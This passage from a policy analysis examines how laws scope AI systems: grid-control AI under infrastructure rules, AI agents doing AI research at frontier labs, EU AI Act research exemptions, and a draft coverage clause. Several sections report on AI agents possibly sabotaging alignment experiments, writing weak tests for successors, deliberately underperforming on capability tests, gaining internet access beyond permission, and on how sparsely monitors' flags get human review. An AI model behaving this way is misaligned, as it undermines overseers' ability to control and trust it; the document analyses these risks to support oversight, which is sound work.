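As introduced in the Montana Legislature, the bill required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test their fallback plans every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement and left only the risk management policy.

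The definition of critical AI may undo even that. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025), a system is critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The act never defines that term. In ordinary English, cutting power to a city is consequential. But if a court borrowed Colorado's meaning, which requires a decision about an individual, it would find that the system in Case B makes no consequential decisions, and the law would hardly ever apply to the infrastructure it names.

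The exclusions suggest the narrower meaning, because they include almost the same four conditions that the AI Act uses to filter its high-risk list, most of which concerns judgements about people. But a court should hesitate to read a section on AI-controlled infrastructure in a way that would make it apply to almost nothing. Montana's drafters seem to have put a test for effects on rights into an infrastructure law without noticing the conflict.

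### Guidance for operational technology

The most specific advice on Case B is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches.

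CISA names two dangers that most infrastructure laws do not mention. A model of an industrial process can drift until its predictions no longer match the equipment, and an AI system can bypass a safety process. The American Hospital Association (2025) summarises the guidance as four principles: understand the risks, assess the business case and the data risks, set up governance and assurance, and build safety and security into the systems. It suggests that hospitals use the guidance for their own energy controls, ventilation and life-safety systems. The guidance therefore reaches hospitals, which the infrastructure entry in Annex III of the AI Act does not list.

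The utility in Case B would find the guidance useful, but could ignore it without breaking any law. A regulator or court might still cite it later as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

### China's critical information infrastructure

China's regulations on critical information infrastructure, in force since September 2021, cover systems based on their national importance. They apply to important networks and information systems in sectors such as energy, transport, water and telecommunications if destruction, loss of function or a data leak could seriously endanger national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest.

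The authority responsible for each sector writes the detailed rules, identifies the systems and notifies their operators. It considers how important a system is to the sector's core business, how much damage its failure would cause, and how far the damage would spread to other sectors. A system that controlled power for 4 million customers would be a strong candidate.

A designated operator must set up a dedicated security department, test its security at least once a year, report major incidents, and undergo a national security review if its purchases could affect national security. These duties mostly protect the system from attackers and untrustworthy suppliers, so an operator could pass every security test while using a model that schedules too little power generation for a heatwave.

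### Does infrastructure law already cover the risk?

The table assumes that the utility operates in each jurisdiction in turn.

| Law | How it selects a system or operator | Does it cover Case B? | What it requires of the AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Commission's draft | Safety function at a designated operator | Probably not | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, Article 6(1b) | Failure would endanger health and safety | Probably | Testing, logs and human oversight |
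| EU resilience and cybersecurity directives | Sector, size or designation | Yes | Nothing specific |
| US reliability standards | Effect on the grid within 15 minutes | Yes, except local distribution | Change control, mainly for security |
| Montana's act | AI that makes a "consequential decision" | Unclear | A policy written after deployment |
| China's infrastructure regulations | National importance | Probably | Nothing specific |

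Some form of infrastructure law covers Case B almost everywhere, even where the AI law does not. A utility could reasonably argue that infrastructure law alone is better. Grid regulators know what makes a grid safe, and their rules apply equally to a neural network, an old control program and an engineer. Adding an AI law could subject the same control room to two regulators, two sets of documents and perhaps conflicting instructions. The 2003 blackout also supports the argument, since an AI law would not have covered FirstEnergy's alarm software.

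The argument is strongest for intrusion and sudden failures. Cybersecurity rules make it harder for an attacker to tamper with the model, and reserve requirements limit the damage if it fails. Operating standards prohibit running power lines too close to their limits, whatever the cause, so they also cover an AI system that does this to cut costs.

US change-control rules are weaker on drift, where a model becomes unreliable while its software stays the same, because they apply when a company alters its software. Suppose the utility trained its system before several large data centres connected to the grid. Demand would no longer follow the patterns the model had learned, but the software would not have changed, so the rules would not prompt a new test. Operators might notice the forecasts getting worse, or they might discover the error only during a rare combination of heat and demand.

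Shared errors are a bigger problem. Infrastructure laws mostly regulate one operator at a time, and operators usually size reserves to cover the loss of one or a few pieces of equipment. If ten utilities bought their schedulers from the same supplier, all ten could underestimate demand on the same afternoon and have no spare power to lend each other. NIS2 allows EU-wide assessments of critical supply chains, which could identify this dependence on one supplier, but they concern security more than model accuracy.

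Human takeover also gets too little attention. Certified operators provide protection only if they still know how to run the grid without the AI. After five years of watching a system that is nearly always right, staff may be slow to notice when it is wrong and out of practice when they have to take over. Montana's deleted requirements for a way back to human control and a yearly test of the fallback plan addressed this problem directly, and they did not depend on how the AI worked.

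So infrastructure law covers Case B incompletely, which is a smaller problem than having no rules. It regulates AI developers much less. NIS2 covers companies that provide data-centre services to others, but its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. If the firm in Case A trained and ran its model in its own data centre, the data-centre rules would not apply to it. They would apply if the firm rented the same servers from another company, but the duties would fall on that company, which may not know what the model is doing.

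## AI that carries out AI research

Infrastructure law has little bearing on what an AI developer does in its own data centre. By late 2026, developers are letting AI agents carry out AI research there, as the firm in Case C does with 40% of its research computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much research they hand to agents, and outside researchers have tested how well the agents do it.

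### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

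A follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often the agents succeed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed, without any help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

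These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not measure the share of OpenAI's research that its agents do. The mix of tasks also changed over the period, and some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. For its September figures, OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether tasks succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in those figures needed at least one human intervention.

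Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents. Claude then investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. No task reached the top level, full autonomy. The measure needs outside checking because Anthropic's own model rates the company's automation, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators verify it.

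METR looked at whether AI was affecting the pace of AI progress. It found that Anthropic's models had recently improved on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But METR had no comparison group, and other changes at Anthropic could explain more of the acceleration than it supposed.

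METR's staff also test public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave models tasks that skilled people had also attempted. They estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model had a 50% chance of completing. In METR's earlier results, this length had doubled every four months for the best models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

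### Designing experiments and choosing problems

A model that can write code may still be a poor scientist. To separate the two skills, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had the tested model only design experiments and interpret results, while the same second AI system did the coding in every run. Each of the eight tasks set a research problem, such as selecting training data, and allowed 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work with the same coding system and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

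The main measure is how much less computing a model needs than an expert to reach the same result. If an expert reaches a score after 20 hours of computing and the model reaches it after 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

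Progress looks less dramatic when measured by final scores. Ignoring how much computing each model used, the best models' results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no acceleration. The tasks also had quick feedback and easily verified results, and the tested model never had to decide which problem was worth studying.

That last skill seems weaker. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated broad directions about as well as human research communities did, but did far worse on specific methods. The benchmark scores proposals on how well they predict what people will do, so a good idea that nobody else had would get little credit.

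OpenAI's researchers reported something similar but saw it changing. According to The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Case C, where people approve only the budget, therefore gives people a smaller role than either company has reported.

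### Why a rights-impact test misses AI-run research

Suppose the agents in Case C try 600 mixtures of training data and keep the one that produces the best coding scores. That mixture also makes the next model slightly worse at flagging answers that may be wrong. The firm sells the model, and a lender builds an assistant on it. A year after the experiment, the assistant misreads an applicant's file without flagging any uncertainty, and the lender refuses the loan.

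Colorado's law could cover the lender's use of the assistant, because the loan decision is the first decision about a person. The lender would have to explain the refusal, but it could not explain the experiment, which it does not know about. Any duty to supervise the experiment based on its effect on this applicant would arise a year too late.

When an AI system carries out AI research, it would be hard to say which of its experiments had affected a particular member of the public. A new model combines the results of many experiments, most of which make only a small difference on their own. When the experiments are run, nobody knows whether their effect on the public will be good or bad, and the same research programme might make the next model more reliable. A rights-impact test works best when a system does something to a person that a court can compare with what would have happened otherwise.

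Some concerns about AI-run research involve no wrongful decision at any stage. If AI progress speeds up until governments cannot keep pace, that could affect everyone, but nobody has a legally enforceable right to slower progress.

### Concerns about speed, and the bottleneck reply

The essay *Measuring AI R&D Automation* asks whether safety research and defences would advance as quickly as dangerous capabilities, and whether people would still understand events in time to respond. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI system will probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

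People at Anthropic already review only a small fraction of the agent activity that its software monitors. In August 2026, the software examined more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second monitor, which examines completed work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed about 50 of those. The software may well choose the 50 that most need review, but if it misses a new kind of misconduct, reviewers are unlikely to find it by chance.

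Sceptics reply that AI cannot easily speed up some steps of research. At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This illustrates Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If review takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the other steps took no time, it would become only five times faster. OpenAI says computing power also limits progress and may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

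The arithmetic is sound but only partly reassuring. When human review is the slowest step, a company under competitive pressure can go faster by reviewing less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) also notes that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration.

### Concerns about inherited flaws and concentrated power

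An agent that helps build its successor could pass on its faults. It might generate misleading training data, or write a weak version of a test that the successor has to pass. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also warns that AI systems might deliberately sabotage alignment experiments. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has warned that if AI systems come to improve themselves, occasional misalignment could become more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control it.

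A new model does not automatically inherit every fault of the model that helped build it, and developers can test each new model again. Faults that lower its scores are fairly easy to notice, but those that appear only in rare situations are harder to find, particularly if the previous model also wrote the tests.

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, which might improve oversight. That would require good judgement about which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and compared their choices with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. AI currently seems better at carrying out safety research than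 at choosing which research to do.

The third concern is power. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that a company could use automated research to build a large lead without governments or the public noticing. The company would also depend less on employees who might refuse to do something dangerous or might report it. In the survey of 101 people that The Rundown AI cites, the median respondent at OpenAI would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents.

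Competition makes it less likely that one company will gain a large lead. OpenAI and Anthropic reported rapid automation within weeks of each other, and competition for the same chips limits how much faster any one company can go. But outsiders can compare only what the companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that it may be difficult to detect an extreme acceleration in advance or to rule one out. This uncertainty is a reason to collect evidence early, but it does not show that governments should restrict the research.

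### Scientific and product-oriented research under the AI Act

The AI Act's two research exemptions could remove Case C from its scope. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models if their developer "specifically developed" them for scientific research and development and put them into service for that "sole purpose". On Pistillo's narrow reading, "specifically" suggests that the developer built the system for research, and "sole" excludes a system that also does other work. Recital 25, which explains both exemptions, adds that other AI systems remain covered even if someone uses them for research.

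If the agents in Case C run on the same model that writes the firm's commercial software, that model has more than one purpose. The firm could answer that it built the agent system, with its tools and instructions, only for research. The exemption in Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether it could cover a system built for research around a general-purpose model.

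The word "scientific" matters more, but the Act does not define it. Recital 25 mentions scientific research and then says the Act should "also" not apply to product-oriented research before release or service. Pistillo infers that these are two categories. A system used only for scientific research can stay exempt after its developer starts using it, whereas a system used for product-oriented research loses its exemption at that point.

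### The analogy with chemicals law

Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research using the definitions in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation. Scientific research means experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance, for example in a pilot plant or full-scale production.

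He takes two tests from these definitions, scale and purpose. In AI, small, controlled experiments on how models behave would count as scientific. He gives the example of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it. Another example is interpretability research, which tries to work out how models compute their answers. Improving the use of chips or finding a better training method would be product-oriented, because such work makes AI more capable or the training pipeline more efficient.

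On this reading, Case C is product-oriented. The agents are trying to improve the next model, and 40% of a large developer's research computing is hard to describe as laboratory scale. Their access to the internet would also matter, since an experiment that can reach another company's servers is not under controlled conditions.

Pistillo discusses several objections to the analogy himself. Scientific projects can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider is, so size is a doubtful sign of a commercial purpose. The GDPR sets no size limit on scientific research, and its preamble calls for interpreting the term broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A lawyer for the firm would probably prefer that definition, which comes from a law much closer to AI than one on chemicals.

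Purpose is also difficult to judge in advance, because research that looks scientific when it begins may lead to a product. An agent studying a theoretical question might discover a new way for models to learn, and a year later the firm might build its next product on the discovery.

A limit in tonnes makes sense for chemicals because larger quantities can usually expose more people. The number of chips used in an experiment is a much less reliable measure of its danger, because a small experiment can teach agents to evade monitoring and a very large one may only improve translation.

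REACH also exempts product-oriented research from some of its rules. A company need not register a substance for five years if it notifies the European Chemicals Agency, which may impose conditions on handling it. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for research. The analogy therefore helps explain why the Act might distinguish the two categories, but a court could reasonably decline to borrow REACH's definitions.

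### The agents and the model they are building

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is released or put into service, whether the research is scientific or commercial. In Case C, the exemption treats the AI agents that do the research differently from the model they are developing.

The model under development can benefit from Article 2(8) because nobody is using it yet, but on Pistillo's reading the agents cannot, because the firm has already put them into service for their intended purpose of doing research. Calling everything in the laboratory development would confuse the agents with the model they are building, since a factory robot is already in use even if every car it builds is a prototype.

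This distinction may be hard to maintain when models improve continuously. If the agents finish a better model on Monday and the firm uses it to run the experiments on Tuesday, the model's exemption should end on Tuesday, even though it has not left the firm and may change again on Wednesday. If the firm later sells that model, systemic-risk duties would also apply to part of its development, because the Commission considers them to start with the large pre-training run. Many of the agents' smaller experiments would come before those duties began.

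### Whether research on the next product is "essential"

Even if neither exemption applies, the Act's duties on general-purpose models bind the firm only if its internal use counts as placing a model on the market. The agents' experiments have no clear effect on anyone's rights, so Case C's coverage under Recital 97 depends mainly on whether the experiments are "essential" to providing a product or service to others.

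The firm could argue that its customers would receive the same service tomorrow if all research stopped today. Research on a future product cannot be essential to providing that product, because it does not exist yet. The wording of the recital supports this argument, since "providing" most naturally describes something that others already receive.

The Commission could answer that a company cannot provide a new model without first developing it. Where models are replaced within months, research may be as necessary to the business as maintaining its servers. But almost every company says its research is essential to its future, so under this reading the exemption for internal processes would cover little of what a research department does.

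The best answer probably depends on how close the research is to a product. If the agents fix faults in a model that customers already use, their work is essential on either reading. If they develop a model with a planned release date, the Commission has a reasonable case. If they explore new training methods and the firm has no plans to sell the result, the process is probably not essential, unless a court decides that the recital, which says models with systemic risk should "always" be covered, overrides the test.

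The firm is less likely to owe duties if each model it develops serves only to develop the next one, which gives it an incentive to choose the arrangement that most worries people concerned about self-improvement. This arrangement would also help the firm under Article 2(6), because research with no product in view looks more scientific.

The firm may be covered for a simpler reason. If the agents run on the model that 3,000 staff use to write the firm's commercial software, that use probably already places the model on the market. The duties then also apply when the research department uses the model. A firm that trained a separate model for its researchers would have a much better chance of avoiding those duties.

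### Rules and company policies that name automated research

If the Act covers the model, its research use is clearly relevant. Recital 110 includes models that train other models among the risks to consider. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, meaning that it could make another risk, such as loss of control, more likely or more severe. According to Pistillo, signatories must also describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months, including through other AI systems. In Case C, that description would have to mention the agents.

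Several developers had already set their own thresholds. Pistillo collects these from the safety policies in force in 2025.

| Developer | What the policy tracked in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability to accelerate AI research, including by improving the system itself |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | Ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | Ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling |
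| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost |

All of these concern what a model can do or how it changes research, so they also apply to a model used only inside the company. They are also vague where a regulator would need precision. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate might count as "substantially" faster under Google's policy, but that policy binds only Google, and METR's estimate was for Anthropic.

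The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not list automated AI research as a catastrophic event. Agents that secretly altered their successor might count as evading their developer's control, but agents that only made research much faster would not match any listed event. The laws also count each incident separately, while the effects of faster research would probably build up across many models.

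The state laws can still cover automated research indirectly. In California, a large developer that includes a threshold for automated research in its published framework can face a penalty for ignoring it, but the developer can revise the threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. China's ethics review, by contrast, probably covers Case C because the case involves research.

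Even a rule that applied to one named model might not slow the research much. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of security concerns. In the training workloads it analysed, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59.2% the following week, but greater use on other models offset about 85% of that fall. A regulator interested in the pace of research would therefore need to look at the company's whole programme.

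### The disclosure proposal of October 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy advocacy group, proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in that work. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

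The proposal is based on the activity itself, so it could cover Case C before the firm released anything or affected an identifiable person. It would also address the main weakness CSET finds in the existing evidence, which depends almost entirely on incomplete and voluntary disclosures. The proposal has some support in the industry. OpenAI wrote in September that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

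A disclosure rule would be of little use without common definitions. OpenAI's 46% measures success on tasks that researchers delegated, while Anthropic's 26% measures the share of all its research that Claude led. Both figures could rise while people kept full control of research priorities, and neither measures whether anyone checked the results. For Case C, the most revealing disclosure would be that people approve the budget but review none of the experiments.

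The strongest objection to disclosure is that a public description of successful research methods could help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. A company could more safely publish the share of research computing that AI agents control and give officials the details in confidence. Officials would need enough expertise to question what they received, because it is hard for outsiders to check a percentage that an AI system calculated about its own company's research.

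## Scoping criteria that would capture these systems

A law requiring companies to disclose AI-run research would still need a scoping criterion for which companies it covers. Toh's call for safeguards on risky uses behind closed doors likewise requires a way to identify those uses. At least six kinds of criterion could do this without depending on a sale or a decision about an individual.

| Criterion | What officials would measure | Case A: unreleased model | Case B: grid control | Case C: AI-run research |
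|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute or tested capability | Operations used in training, or results on dangerous tasks | Yes | No | Yes, if the agents run on the same model |
| Permissions | What the system can do without a person approving each act | Yes, if it can change code unreviewed | Yes | Yes |
| Function | Customers who would lose a service, and for how long | No | Yes | No |
| AI-run research | Research computing that AI directs | No | No | Yes |
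| Extent of internal use | Users, or hours of agent work, in a month | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company | Yearly spending on AI research and development | Probably | No | Probably |

### Training compute and tested capability

US frontier laws and the EU's AI Act already use compute thresholds, mainly because they are practical. Regulators can see which companies are scaling up pretraining by tracking the resources it needs, and can roughly predict what a given run will produce (Caputo, 2025).

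But the compute total depends heavily on which operations a developer counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a threshold if the rules let them leave out discarded branches and repeated computations. Suppose a final training run takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations, abandoned runs take 3 × 10²⁵, and generating training data with an older model takes 4 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ is above the US states' threshold, but the final run alone is below it.

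In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a problem that better accounting would not solve. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold, should the law cover the successor because of its ancestry? In Case C, the research aims to find such designs, so the firm's next model could fall outside a compute threshold because the research succeeded.

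A capability test avoids this by measuring what the model can do. Kwon and Casper suggest that signs of sophisticated deception or advanced abilities in biology could trigger a new assessment. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, want the US government to see more of these systems through expanded evaluations.

But if coverage depends on capability, a company could avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. A model might also deliberately underperform on capability tests. Capability is more useful for deciding how much a company must do once the law covers it.

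### Permissions

A criterion based on a system's permissions comes closest to covering all three cases. Officials can start from Stix and colleagues' division of permissions into access, writing and execution, and a company's access-control settings already record much of this information. Kwon and Casper suggest a similar trigger based on whether a system reaches sensitive infrastructure or operates with reduced safeguards.

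*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) analyses risk from both AI systems and malicious employees in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity, which includes permissions, is probably the easiest of the three to verify, because a company can show an inspector which credentials an agent holds but can hardly prove what the agent is disposed to do.

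A company could evade the test by having people approve changes in name only. An engineer who approves 5,000 changes in an eight-hour day has about six seconds for each. California's test of human involvement in automated decisions addresses this by counting only reviewers who understand the output and can change the result. Approval by a second AI agent would not count either.

The OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face breach were not supposed to have open internet access, so a list of their authorised permissions would have omitted the access that mattered most. A legal test should therefore ask what a system is technically able to do, including through any gaps the developer has found and left open.

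### Control of an essential service

For Case B, officials could count the customers who would lose power if the system failed, and estimate for how long. US reliability standards, the earlier of the two OMB memos and Article 6(1b) of the AI Act all take the consequences of failure into account in some form. None depends on how much computing went into the model.

Kwon and Casper also discuss functional criteria, but theirs include whether an organisation relies on a system for consequential work. That criterion would also cover Case A and a lot of accounting software.

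The utility could try to stay under a customer threshold by dividing its system into 100 regional controllers, each serving 40,000 customers. If all of them ran the same model and received the same updates, one fault could still affect every customer, so the law should count them together. The utility might instead describe the system as advisory and have an operator click to confirm each command. Officials would then have to check whether the operator had enough time and information to refuse.

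### How much research AI directs

Delaney and colleagues argue that detailed reporting on automated research could give governments early warning that AI capabilities are accelerating. The disclosure proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which DiMolfetta reported in October, also focuses on automated research. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, goes much further. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would limit the share of computing that goes to AI research and delay the use of new models for that research.

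The amount of research computing that AI directs is a better basis for coverage than the percentage it directs. A developer whose agents direct 40% of its research computing could halve that figure by doubling the total and giving all the extra capacity to human researchers, even though its agents would be doing as much as before. A tiny laboratory could have a very high percentage without doing anything a regulator needs to know about. The percentage is more useful as something for developers to report.

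Either measure depends on what counts as research. A company could move its agents into a department called product engineering, so the law should define research as work that aims to improve an AI model, whichever department does it. The law would also need the same rule on nominal approval, because a researcher could otherwise approve 600 agent-designed experiments just by ticking a box beside each one.

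### A number for "extensively"

California's SB 53 requires a company's safety framework to justify its safeguards before the company uses a model extensively (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law does not set a numerical threshold for extensive use.

Kwon and Casper mention a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computing used to run a model. They think this limit would be harder to game than a test of function and would restrict how long a company could run a model before complying, though it might not track risk closely.

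A simpler definition would count internal use as extensive if, in any 30-day period, more than 100 people use a model for their work or agents running on it work more than 16,000 hours in total. A hundred full-time employees work about 16,000 hours in a month, so the two limits represent roughly the same amount of labour. Ten researchers directing 2,000 agents would reach the hours limit in eight hours. The firm in Case A would pass the limit on people when its 101st employee used the model.

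The assessment has to be due soon after internal use begins. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. An assessment due three months after internal use began would have come too late for any of those six weeks.

A company could easily manipulate its hours of agent work by running fewer agents on faster chips, so officials might eventually need to measure inference compute instead. Versions from the same training run should count together, since a company could otherwise reset the count by renaming its model. Safety testing should not count towards the limit, or companies would have a reason to do less of it.

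### The company as the unit of regulation

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer rather than its models or their uses. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing advanced general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug manufacturers. A manufacturer's later actions rarely make a finished drug more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. An AI developer can similarly create risks that can't be found by examining any single model. It might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that contains information about biological weapons.

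This approach suits internal models especially well because the duties don't depend on when one model ends and the next begins. A company that fine-tunes its model every day would report major new capabilities at regular intervals and big decisions in between. The duties would apply to a prototype even if officials didn't know it existed. In July, a law of this kind would have covered OpenAI's prototype from the start.

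A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Banking and employment law already have tests for companies under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

They take a different objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, many of the companies and people using them will be far too small for a spending threshold to cover. They admit they have no very good answer beyond a strong case for making infrastructure more resilient. Their proposal also sets aside narrow systems such as the one in Case B.

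Under company-based regulation, a government regulator could share the work with a self-regulatory organisation. Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes one whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court. The US executive branch is considering such an organisation. Critics worry that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling.

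### A draft clause

A new law should keep the rights-impact test. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly treats automated decision systems and frontier models as separate subjects of legislation because they have different abilities, purposes and ways of failing.

Stretching the rights-impact test to cover these systems would risk burdening ordinary uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI with a material effect on a consumer's access to services and opportunities. They argue that the bill might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

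The clause below is this reference's own proposal. It adds other triggers to the rights-impact test and joins them with "or", so a system needs to meet only one.

> This Act applies to an organisation that develops or uses an AI system if:
>
> (a) the system materially influences a decision about an individual's access to work, education, credit, housing, healthcare or essential public services;
>
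> (b) the organisation spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, or has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
>
> (c) the system can run code or change other software without a person approving each act;
>
> (d) the system controls electricity, gas, water, heating or communications without a person approving each act; or
>
> (e) AI systems direct at least 25% of the computing that the organisation uses for AI research.
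>
> It makes no difference whether anyone has sold or released the system.

The two thresholds are not equally well supported. The $1 billion spending threshold in (b) comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan, and the compute threshold matches the one in California, New York and Illinois, though they note that no research shows models becoming especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Using both helps capture a firm like the one in Case A, which might spend only $900 million a year but has trained a model well above the compute threshold.

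The 25% threshold in (e) is the weakest criterion. It is close to Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude led in August 2026, but that figure is a share of tasks, while the threshold is a share of computing. There is no evidence that risk rises sharply at 25%.

### Testing the clause on harmless systems

The clause covers all three invented cases, but it should leave out most ordinary AI. Three more invented systems serve as controls:

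- a university interpretability lab with 64 advanced chips, where agents direct 70% of the experiments on models that other organisations have trained
- a 20-person firm that rents a coding agent and lets it update the firm's billing website overnight
- a controller that adjusts the heating in a building with 200 flats

The first draft covers all three, so it needs changing.

The coding agent meets (c) because it can change software unsupervised. It could send out wrong bills, but consumer and contract law already deal with those. A new law is needed for permissions over AI itself, such as the power to alter a model's training or switch off its monitoring. Limiting (c) to large general-purpose models would exclude the small firm but could still cover the lab, because interpretability researchers often change a model's weights to see what happens, and some downloadable models took more than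 10²⁵ operations to train. Trigger (c) should therefore apply only to models that the organisation trained itself.

The lab also meets (e), but it would not if (e) used an amount of computing instead of a percentage. An advanced chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, and achieves 40% of that in practice, does about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year. The lab's 64 chips could do about 8 × 10²³, well under a limit of 10²⁵. Reaching that limit in a year would take about 800 chips.

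The heating controller meets (d) because the first draft gives no minimum size. US utilities must already send the Department of Energy an emergency report when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more, so that is a reasonable starting point. Germany has generally set its threshold for critical infrastructure much higher, at 500,000 people served. With these changes, three of the triggers read:

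> (c) the system can, without a person approving each act, change the training, weights or monitoring of a general-purpose model that the organisation trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; or
>
> (d) the system controls electricity, gas, water, heating or communications, and its failure could cut off the service, or make it unsafe, for more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour; or
>
> (e) AI systems direct AI research that uses more than 10²⁵ operations a year.

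| System | First draft | Amended clause | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (b), (c) | (b), and (c) if it can alter its own training or monitoring | Notification and a risk assessment |
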